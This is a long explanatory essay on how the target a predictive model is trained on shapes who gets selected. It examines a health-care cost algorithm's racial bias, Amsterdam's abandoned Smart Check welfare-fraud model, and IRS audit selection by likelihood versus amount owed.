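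Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. Pulse oximeters, described in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health care organisations, are a contrasting case. They estimate blood oxygen from light that passes through the skin, and they are less accurate for Black patients. Comparing their estimates with actual blood oxygen reveals the error, whereas comparing the care management algorithm's predictions with actual cost reveals no fault.

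A count of the patients selected would not have raised suspicion either. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those above the automatic cut-off, so they looked over-represented. Because they were sicker on average, an algorithm that ranked patients by illness would have selected even more of them.

### What the figure of 46.5 percent measures

The study is best known for its estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Many readers assume that this is what happened when the researchers trained the algorithm on illness instead of cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes it that way. In fact the researchers did not retrain anything to get this figure. They kept the original scores and simulated an exchange of patients:

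1. They compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it.
2. If the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they gave that patient the White patient's place.
3. They repeated this until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill.

The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows when the algorithm calculates the scores. It also moved only Black patients in and White patients out, whereas a new label would also raise the scores of sick White patients whom the old label had missed. The figure therefore measures how far the original selection was from treating equally sick patients equally at the margin, and is a poor forecast of what a new label would achieve. The figure may also be sensitive to details of the analysis. Mullainathan's undated slides, *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, describe the same exchange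 but give 36.1 percent, without explaining the difference.

### The same data with three labels

To test the effect of a new label, the researchers trained three algorithms of their own. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. All three used the same patients, inputs and training method, and again left out race, so any difference in the results came from the label.

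They trained the algorithms on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The results below are for the 3 percent of test patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
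| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the high-scoring group, from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. The rise in the simulated exchange, to 46.5 percent, was much larger. The new high-scoring group accounted for about 40 percent more of the chronic conditions than the old one, and for almost as much of the avoidable cost. However, the new score predicted total cost less accurately.

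The experiment clearly shows that the label affects who gets selected, but it is weaker evidence that the new selection is better. An algorithm trained to predict chronic conditions should find more of them than one trained to predict something else, so that result partly follows from the choice of label. The share of selected patients who are Black does not by itself measure success either, since the purpose was to help the right patients, not to reach a particular proportion. The original comparison is stronger evidence, because several kinds of medical data all showed that the cost-based scores understated illness among Black patients.

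A later reanalysis, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), again trained two models that differed only in their label and found that the health label substantially reduced the gap. The difference between the two models was 0.47 chronic conditions, in a group of patients who averaged 1.35. This supports the original result with a different method, but it concerns the same case, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in another health system.

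### The manufacturer's response

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on its own data for 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed only the label, replacing it with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. According to the summary that *Science* printed with the article, such a change "eliminates" the bias, which overstates this result.

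UnitedHealth Group sold the algorithm as part of a product called Impact Pro. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the company, telling it to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth publicly defended the product, saying the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The model did predict cost well, which nobody had disputed. The objection was to using predicted cost to decide who needed help.

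Its subsidiary Optum argued more convincingly, in a news report kept in the AI Incident Database, that the researchers' conclusion was misleading because health systems were supposed to combine the score with other information, above all the doctor's expertise. The study had tested whether this happened. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking at random from patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score groups would have given 26.9 percent. So doctors corrected little of the bias, if any, although administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

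It is unclear whether Optum changed the product it sells. According to a press report reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2019), the company had not commented on whether it would adopt the researchers' adjustments.

### Whether other health systems changed their labels

The study changed the advice that health systems receive. The researchers set up an initiative at the University of Chicago to help organisations examine their algorithms, and in their playbook they advise managers to write down what an algorithm should ideally predict next to what it actually predicts. They found similar mismatches elsewhere. One emergency triage score, for example, is based partly on how many resources a patient will probably use, although hospitals want to know who needs immediate attention. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a check on whether the prediction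 target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Another group developed AEquity, a tool for comparing possible labels. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, they tested it on cost and illness labels with only 1,024 patient records.

There is much less evidence about what health systems do. In 2021, the playbook, which drew on work with dozens of organisations, still reported biased algorithms throughout the health care system. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a more recent review, reports that researchers often measure health by spending or by how often people use services. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a survey in which only 5 of 84 studies of decision support for surgery reported any analysis of equity. These works suggest that the problem persists, but none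 counts how many health systems have replaced cost with another label.

### Diagnoses also depend on access to care

A label that counts chronic conditions doesn't depend on the price of care, but a doctor still has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record. Discover's *How bias can creep into health care algorithms and data* gives the example of silent heart attacks, which cause lasting damage but few symptoms. If no doctor diagnoses the heart attack, an algorithm that learns from medical records will treat the patient as someone who never had one.

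The playbook describes diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure as much less biased than cost, but acknowledges that they exist only for patients who come to a clinic. If Black patients are less likely to receive a diagnosis when they are ill, the study understated the difference in illness. For example, if doctors had diagnosed 90 percent of White patients' chronic conditions and 75 percent of Black patients', the recorded averages of 3.8 and 4.8 would represent about 4.2 and 6.4 actual conditions. The difference would then be about 50 percent instead of 26 percent, and a model trained on the recorded conditions would account for only part of it.

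*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a version of this problem that medical researchers have long known. Doctors order the definitive test for a disease only for some patients, so a model's accuracy among those patients can differ greatly from its accuracy among everyone else. Statistical corrections exist, but they need information that the records lack. A method by Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) builds on techniques that can recover the real outcome from a faulty record if it is known how often the record is wrong.

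One health care organisation tried to collect the missing information so that it could offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes. The common approach is to train an algorithm on all patients to find those with a high blood sugar result, but this treats untested patients as healthy. The organisation instead trained its algorithm only on patients who had taken the test, used it to predict blood sugar for those who had not, and planned to send home-testing kits to those with the highest predictions. Early results suggested that the algorithm was finding disproportionately many people of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods.

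The kits will show how many of these patients have high blood sugar. To learn whom the algorithm missed, the organisation would also have to test a random sample of patients with low predictions, as lawyers do with discarded emails.

### Being ill and benefiting from a programme

Even a perfect measure of illness would not identify the patients who benefit most. In *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, Autor (2025) identifies the link between need and benefit as the study's key assumption. Suppose one patient has a 60 percent chance of a hospital stay next year, which the programme would reduce to 55 percent. Another has a 30 percent chance, which it would reduce to 15 percent. Ranking by illness or by cost would put the first patient ahead, even though the second would benefit three times as much.

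Doctors sometimes act on this difference. In a talk about tests for heart attacks, Obermeyer (2023) pointed out that a doctor may know a frail patient is at high risk and still not order a test, because treatment would do little good. The care management doctors may have reasoned similarly. The patients they enrolled had no more chronic conditions than randomly selected patients with similar scores would have had. That looks like poor judgement if the programme is for the sickest patients, but it could be good judgement if the doctors were choosing people a nurse could help. The study had no measure of benefit, so it can't show whether the doctors chose well.

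The choice between labels is therefore less obvious than the comparison with total cost suggests. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put patients in hospital. If so, avoidable cost may reflect the programme's benefit better than a count of chronic conditions does, although it would select fewer Black patients. But "avoidable" cost here is simply spending on emergency visits and hospital stays, some of which the programme could not have prevented.

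A health system could measure benefit directly by offering places to a random selection of the patients it is considering and comparing their outcomes with those of the other patients. It would need enough patients to see who benefits and who does not, because an average can hide these differences. It would still have to decide what the programme is for, because some people would give a place to the sickest patient even if another would benefit more.

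## Amsterdam's attempt to flag welfare applications worth investigating

Amsterdam trained a model on its employees' past judgements about which welfare cases deserved an investigation, whereas the hospital's algorithm learned from costs, which were a poor measure of illness but at least a recorded fact. The city began designing the system, called Smart Check, in 2019, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by investigative journalists, draws on documents and code that the city released and on tests that city staff ran for the journalists.

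### What the city wanted

An Amsterdam caseworker who finds a welfare application suspicious can pass it to an investigator, who may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. The investigation may delay payments. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center, cites city figures showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

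In internal documents, the city set the goal of investigating fewer applicants and rejecting a higher share of those it did investigate. The model also had to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city wanted to keep people out of debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

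These aims sometimes require flagging different applications. If an investigator corrects a mistake on a form, the applicant may avoid a debt, but the share of investigations that end in rejection does not rise.

### From application to flag

The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city's public description of the system, sets out the procedure for the pilot:

1. The city ran every new welfare application through the model.
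2. The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses.
3. If the score was above 0.56, the model labelled the application "investigation worthy" and the city sent it to the enforcement department.
4. An enforcement employee checked whether the application really deserved an investigation, and if so, a colleague carried one out.
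5. An employee of the income department made the final decision on the benefit.

Income staff handled the applications that the model did not flag, and could still refer one for investigation.

The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal a person's ethnic background. They also chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each feature contributed to a score. An employee could see that having three previous addresses had raised an applicant's score, but not whether earlier investigators had been right to suspect such people.

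### What "investigation worthy" meant

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using the outcomes that city employees had recorded. These outcomes are easy to mistake for findings of fraud, but fraud requires an intention to deceive. Someone can also make an honest error, or be ineligible for welfare without having made an error at all. Four invented applications show how far the categories can diverge:

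| Application | Fraud | Error | Ineligible | Worth investigating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man hides a well-paid job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if anything gives him away |
| A woman forgets a savings account containing €150 | No | Yes | No | Depends on the employee |
| A man truthfully reports savings above the legal limit | No | No | Yes | No, the form is enough to reject him |
| A woman has just moved, so her address doesn't match the city's records | No | No | No | Perhaps, until she explains |

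The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, and the last column suggests why. Two employees can agree on every fact about the woman who moved and still disagree about whether the mismatch justified an investigation. One may think it did because somebody had to ask about it, while the other may think it didn't because there was nothing to find.

Sennay Ghebreab, director of a University of Amsterdam research lab that the city consulted, warned about historical bias in such data. If employees had wrongly judged people in one ethnic group more often than others, the model could rate people in that group as more likely to cheat. As with medical cost, testing the model against the recorded labels would not reveal this bias.

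The records also covered only people someone had already decided to investigate. If caseworkers had never suspected a certain kind of applicant, the model had no examples from which to learn whether such applicants were worth investigating.

### Why a model can look better in training than in use

More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 percent of people. This difference in base rates is enough to make a good test result misleading.

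Suppose a model flags 60 percent of the applications that deserve investigation and 30 percent of those that don't. These invented rates apply to both columns below, each of which covers 1,000 applications.

| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 500 | 70 |
| Not worth investigating | 500 | 930 |
| Rightly flagged | 300 | 42 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 279 |
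| All flagged | 450 | 321 |
| Precision | about 67% | about 13% |

Two out of three flags are right in the first column, but just over one in eight are right in the second, because many more people could be flagged by mistake. Caseworkers who flag 7 percent would send 70 of the 1,000 applications to an investigator, while the model would send 321.

Even the 7 percent base rate may be too high, because it counts the applications that caseworkers flagged, and more than half of the investigations found nothing. If only 3 percent of applications deserved investigation, the model's precision would be about 6 percent.

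A score also means something different for ordinary applications than for the training cases. Suppose that half of the training cases were worth investigating and that the model's scores were accurate probabilities for those cases. A score of 0.56 then means a 56 percent chance that a training case is worth investigating, or odds of about 1.27 to 1. Among ordinary applications, the odds before scoring are 7 to 93 instead of even. Multiplying 1.27 by 7/93 gives an ordinary applicant with the same score odds of about 0.096 to 1, or a 9 percent chance. To flag only people with at least a 56 percent chance, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

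This correction assumes that the two populations differ only in how common each kind of application is. That is doubtful here, because even the innocent people in the training data had looked suspicious enough to be investigated. Ordinary applicants might score lower, and the model had little information about them.

Lighthouse Reports thought the city could easily have dealt with excessive flagging by raising the cut-off. Suppose that with a higher cut-off, the model flags 30 percent of the applications worth investigating and 3 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 applications, it would then flag 49 instead of 321, and its precision would rise to 43 percent, but it would miss 49 of the 70 worth investigating instead of 28. A higher cut-off can reduce the number of investigations, but the city also wanted the model to choose better than its caseworkers, which depends on how well the model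 ranks applicants.

### Four ways to compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants

Lighthouse Reports published results for the first version of the model, which allow several comparisons between applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
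| False positive rate: wrong flags as a share of people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures, the model appeared to treat non-Dutch applicants worse. On the fourth, it appeared to treat Dutch applicants worse, because its flags on them were more often wrong. The figures imply a base rate of about 47 percent among Dutch applicants and 60 percent among the others, so they describe a sample closer to the training data than to everyday applications.

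The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) tells developers to select a fairness measure using a decision chart called the "Fairness tree". For Smart Check, the city chose the false positive share, reasoning that unjustified investigations harm people and that this harm should be spread evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

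The false positive share is a percentage of everyone in the group, including those who do deserve an investigation, so two groups can have the same share even if the model flags innocent people more often in one of them. Only 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, compared with 53 percent of the Dutch. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share from 17.7 to 13.7 percent to match the Dutch one, the model would still have flagged 34 percent of the innocent non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent of the innocent Dutch ones. A person who has done nothing wrong would probably care more about that difference than about whether the shares match.

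All four measures also depend on the labels. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model rightly flagged about 354 and wrongly flagged 177. If employees had been too suspicious and 35 of those 354 people had not deserved an investigation, there would be 212 wrong flags. The false discovery rate, the one measure that seemed to favour non-Dutch applicants, would rise to 40 percent for them and no longer show a difference between the groups.

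### What the impossibility theorem rules out

If two groups have different base rates, and a system flags some people rightly and some wrongly in each, it cannot have the same recall, false positive rate and precision for both groups. This result is often called the impossibility theorem. Lighthouse Reports makes a broader claim based on it, saying mathematics guarantees that reducing bias as measured by the false positive rate will "invariably" increase it by another measure when base rates differ.

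The reason is the same arithmetic that made precision collapse at a base rate of 7 percent. For any group, the number of wrong flags for each right one is

(false positive rate ÷ recall) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate.

If two groups have the same recall and false positive rate, the first part is the same for both. The rest depends only on the base rate, so precision has to differ if the base rates do. With the invented recall of 60 percent and false positive rate of 30 percent, precision would be about 64 percent for the Dutch applicants and 75 percent for the others.

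The conflict would disappear if the system made no wrong flags or if the base rates were equal. Even under the theorem, two of the three quantities can match, and a better model can narrow several gaps at once. Suppose a new model flagged 80 percent of the applications worth investigating and 10 percent of the others in both groups. The gap in false positive rates would shrink from 18 percentage points to zero, the gap in the share flagged from 18 points to about 9, and the gap in false discovery rates from 6 points to under 5. The trade-offs are much harder to avoid when developers adjust a model without making it more accurate.

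The theorem also allows most of the measures in the table to be equal across groups. The false positive share is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so if any two of these are equal across groups, the third is too. Amsterdam could have come very close to equality on all three by ignoring the model's scores for non-Dutch applicants and flagging 34.6 percent of them at random. About 40 percent of those flags would have been wrong, almost the same as for the Dutch. All three measures can therefore be nearly equal across groups even if the model is useless for one group.

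### The first test and the correction

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30 percent more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women.

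The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, and their mistakes more often affected women and Dutch nationals. Testing only the model would have shown the city that it was biased, but not how it differed from the process it was supposed to replace.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training case counted, a technique called reweighting. Suppose there are 500 training cases from each group. Investigators considered 300 of the non-Western cases worth investigating, but only 200 of the Western ones. The developers could then use these weights:

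| Group | Worth investigating | Weight | Not worth investigating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 200 | 1.25 | 300 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 300 | 0.83 | 200 | 1.25 |

Each of the four sets now counts as 250 cases, so the two groups have the same base rate in the weighted data. A feature that is merely more common among non-Western applicants no longer helps the model predict the label. The developers need people's nationalities to calculate the weights, but the model doesn't use nationality when it scores an application.

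The weights correct for prejudice if the labels differed because investigators were harsher on non-Western applicants. But if the groups themselves differed in some relevant way, such as how often the forms confused people, the weights hide a real difference. The labels alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

After reweighting, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same, but the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that difference increased. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

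In the city's internal tests, the model was 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, took the results as permission to continue. According to the public register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at recognising which applications deserved investigation.

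### The pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city says it started in April. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations mostly increased, and flagged applications were about as likely to deserve investigation as under the old process. The bias had reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

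The City of Amsterdam's later overview of the project gives a different account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The overview contains no figures, whereas the journalists had tables of right and wrong flags from the city, so their account of performance is better supported. But they compared the model with an old process that, they write, it had fully replaced, so there were no caseworkers' decisions from the same weeks to compare. In the Pulitzer Center version, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. If so, a direct comparison should have been possible.

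The two accounts are easier to reconcile on bias, because the pilot could show a worrying pattern and still be too small to prove that the model was biased. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 of the 800 women and 80 of the 800 men, it would have wrongly flagged women about 22 percent more often. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, that figure would be 3 percent.

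De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. More data might not have settled this, because a statistical disparity is not the same as unlawful discrimination. TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) reports that lawyers and data scientists often still don't know how far the quantitative methods overlap with the legal test.

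### What remains unexplained

The base rate and the low cut-off adequately explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why its bias changed direction. Reweighting might have gone too far, although the city's check before the pilot had found the model balanced. If the developers ran that check on data they had already used to diagnose the problem, the weights may have suited those applications but not the new ones. The people who applied in the summer of 2023 may also have differed from earlier applicants, or part of the reversal may have been chance.

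Alternatively, the people who judged the flags may have changed their standard. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as caseworkers had before. That may be a coincidence, but each count of wrong flags depends on employees' opinions about which applications deserved an investigation, and the enforcement staff knew that the model had selected the applications they were reviewing. The city trained them not to rely too much on the model. It would have learned more by mixing in unflagged applications without telling them, as the STAIRS researchers did with missed documents. This would also have helped it estimate how many applications worth investigating the model overlooked.

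The journalists could not investigate these explanations very far because European data protection law prevented the city from giving them records about individual applicants. Instead, they wrote tests, and city employees ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to the organisation's knowledge. The journalists had to trust the numbers, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. They were more concerned that the city could not reproduce some of its own work, including the original split between training and test data. The results for the reweighted model also differed from the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were much the same.

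The totals covered one characteristic at a time, such as gender or nationality. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could look fair on each characteristic and still discriminate against, for example, women with a migration background. Suppose there are 100 people in each of four groups, and the model wrongly flags 20 Dutch men, 10 Dutch women, 10 migrant men and 20 migrant women. Men and women each have 30 wrong flags per 200 people, as do Dutch people and migrants, but migrant women are wrongly flagged twice as often as Dutch women. To detect this, the journalists would have needed totals for each combination of characteristics, and with 1,600 applications many of those totals would have been small.

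### Disagreement about the aim

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year to test and improve the model. He thought the city had been right to treat it as an experiment that might fail.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found the decision hard to accept because it returned the work to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Reweighting can change a model's pattern of mistakes, but nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. The city's register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still contains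 the pre-pilot claims about fairness and accuracy.

Many critics had objected to the project's purpose from the start. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, told the city in March 2022 to stop the project. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. The developers responded by removing age and other features, but the council's main objection was to the search itself. Anke van der Vliet, one of its members, agreed that the old process discriminated too. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the cost of living and the distrust recipients face.

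Henk Kroon, who helps people on welfare, feared that officials would use the system to avoid responsibility and that its mistakes would be harder to correct. De Zwart doubted that judging people by data on past behaviour was legitimate at all. In November 2023 he advised the city to end the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and nobody had shown that it was necessary.

These objections would apply even if the labels had been accurate and the error rates equal. They do less to justify the old process, in which caseworkers also judged every applicant and sent some innocent people to investigators. The advocates could oppose both without contradicting themselves, but the city still had to decide how to check applications. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that examines such systems, takes a middle position, accepting risk profiling of welfare recipients only under strict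 conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender. Bodaar, who had helped plan Smart Check, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. The city's 3,400 past investigations would be little help as training data because they do not include people who never applied. The city would first have to identify some of these people in another way, for instance by interviewing a random sample of low-income residents.

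## Tax audits chosen by likelihood of error or by money owed

Amsterdam's labels recorded employees' opinions about people already under suspicion. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has better data because it also audits a random sample of taxpayers, checking their returns almost line by line. These audits show how much tax people failed to report, whether or not anyone had suspected them. But the IRS still has to decide what its score should predict, and that decision changes whom it audits.

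Suppose one taxpayer has an 80 percent chance of owing an extra $500, and another has a 20 percent chance of owing an extra $20,000. Even if its scores are perfectly accurate, the agency will audit the first taxpayer if it ranks people by the likelihood of an error, and the second if it ranks them by the expected amount owed. The expected amount is $400 for the first (80 percent of $500) and $4,000 for the second (20 percent of $20,000).

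Cost can reverse the order again. Suppose the agency can audit the first taxpayer by letter for $25, but has to send an examiner to the second for $400:

| | 100 taxpayers like the first | 100 taxpayers like the second |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that find unpaid tax | 80 | 20 |
| Audits that find nothing | 20 | 80 |
| Unpaid tax found | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of the audits | $2,500 | $40,000 |
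| Tax found per dollar spent | $16 | $10 |

With $40,000 to spend, the agency could audit 100 people like the second and find $400,000, or 1,600 people like the first and find $640,000. But the cheaper audits would also trouble 320 people who owed nothing, compared with 80 for the more expensive ones.

### Models trained on random audits

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) compared selecting taxpayers by likelihood and by amount, using data from about 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They trained some models to predict the probability that a taxpayer had understated the tax due by more than $200, and others to predict the amount understated. They trained the models on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. They then selected the top 0.644 percent of taxpayers in each model's ranking, which was the average share that the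 IRS audited in those years.

One of the likelihood models used a simple linear method similar to the one the IRS had long relied on. The others used random forests and gradient boosting, more flexible methods that combine many decision trees. The results are simulated yearly totals for the whole country:

| Method | What it predicted | Tax found | Audits that found $200 or less | Cost to the IRS |
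|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model | Likelihood | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $210 million |
| Random forest | Likelihood | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $80 million |
| Gradient boosting | Likelihood | $4.05 billion | 4.2% | $80 million |
| Random forest | Amount | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $500 million |
| Gradient boosting | Amount | $10.20 billion | 20.0% | $500 million |

The flexible models trained to predict the likelihood of error rarely selected anyone who had reported correctly, but they found less money than the simple model. When the random forest predicted the amount owed instead, it found more than three times as much.

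The choice of target also affected which income groups were selected. The random forest that predicted the likelihood of error selected mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody from the highest-earning fifth. When the target was the amount owed, audit rates rose with income across almost the whole income range, as they would if the IRS knew in advance exactly what each person owed.

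A likelihood model would ignore high earners, even though the random audits showed that they misreport more often, because their errors are harder to predict. Suppose that half the people in a low-income group each have a 95 percent chance of an error and the other half a 5 percent chance, while everyone in a high-income group has a 70 percent chance. Errors are more common in the high-income group, 70 percent against 50, but a model that ranks people by likelihood will put the error-prone half of the low-income group ahead of everyone else.

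Predicting amounts also leads to more needless audits. Black and colleagues put the number of audits at 1,125,000, so the random forest would have selected about 39,000 people whose audits turned up little or nothing when it predicted likelihood, and about 262,000 when it predicted amounts. The extra $7.2 billion works out to roughly $32,000 for each additional person audited needlessly. The data can't show whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

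The researchers also tried keeping likelihood of error as the target and adding fairness measures like those Amsterdam considered. When they trained the random forest to give people who had misreported the same chance of an audit in every income group, the unpaid tax found fell to $0.69 billion. Changing the target brought audit rates closer to the pattern of unpaid tax and raised more money.

These simulations do not show how the agency's own software would have performed, because the researchers lacked access to its exact models. Random audits also miss some evasion by people with high incomes, so even these labels understate what some taxpayers owe.

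### A fixed budget

The audits chosen by the amount models would have cost about $500 million a year, four times the $125 million that Black and colleagues estimated the IRS was spending. When they took audits from the top of each random forest's ranking until the $125 million ran out, the likelihood model's audits found $3.7 billion and the amount model's only $2.2 billion. The amount model's audits were more expensive, so the budget covered fewer of them.

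They then ranked taxpayers by the predicted return on each dollar of audit cost. The model that predicted the amount owed now found $21.1 billion within the same budget, but it selected almost only lower-income taxpayers. Audits of the highest-earning tenth cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits.

Those audits are cheap partly because of how the IRS chooses to run them. It usually audits people who claim tax credits by sending a letter asking for proof, and if they don't answer, it treats the claim as wrong. An earlier study that Black and colleagues cite found that up to 75 percent of such audits ended against the taxpayer because of a missing reply, an undeliverable letter or insufficient documents.

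There is also evidence that auditing poorer people is not the best use of money. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) used the agency's internal accounts and enforcement records, and found that an extra dollar spent auditing the highest-earning tenth brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. The simulation combined the cost of ordinary audits with the findings of line-by-line audits, so it probably overstated what a cheap audit by letter would recover.

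### The observed gap between Black and other taxpayers

Black and colleagues compared audit rates by income. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared them by race in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, using about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood.

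They calculated the gap in two ways. In the first, someone with a 70 percent probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This understates the gap because it mixes people of different races in each group's average. In the second, they fitted a straight line to audit rates at different probabilities and compared its values at 0 and 100 percent. This overstates the gap because taxpayers with a higher estimated probability of being Black faced more audits even among people of the same race. They confirmed both tendencies with about 2.5 million taxpayers whose race appeared in North Carolina voter records, so the true gap probably lies between the two estimates.

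The first method gives an IRS audit rate of 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for others, a ratio of 2.9. The second gives a ratio of 4.7.

Much of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes. The credit is refundable, so if it is larger than a person's tax bill, the government pays them the difference. Among claimants, the IRS audited 3.00 percent of Black taxpayers and 1.04 percent of others, by the lower estimate. This difference accounts for 70 to 73 percent of the overall gap in Elzayn and colleagues' preferred breakdown, but its share ranges from 32 to 83 percent in other breakdowns.

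Black claimants did underreport more on average, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers found that the IRS audited them more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts. The agency probably didn't treat identical returns differently by race either, because it chooses most EITC audits using software that has no information about race.

### Simulated audits with a different target

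Elzayn and colleagues suspected that the gap depended on what the IRS was looking for. A person who claims the EITC can underreport tax by overstating the credit, hiding income or inventing deductions. But according to public documents, the agency's main program for selecting EITC returns was meant to find people who didn't qualify for refundable credits.

The researchers trained one model to predict the dollar amount of wrongly claimed credits and another to predict all the tax a person had failed to report. They trained and tested both on random audits of EITC claimants, and had each model select 1.45 percent of claimants, the share that the IRS actually audited. They also simulated an agency that knew the audit results in advance.

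| How returns were selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Observed: IRS audits of 2014 returns | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Simulated: predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Simulated: predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Simulated: known credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Simulated: known total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

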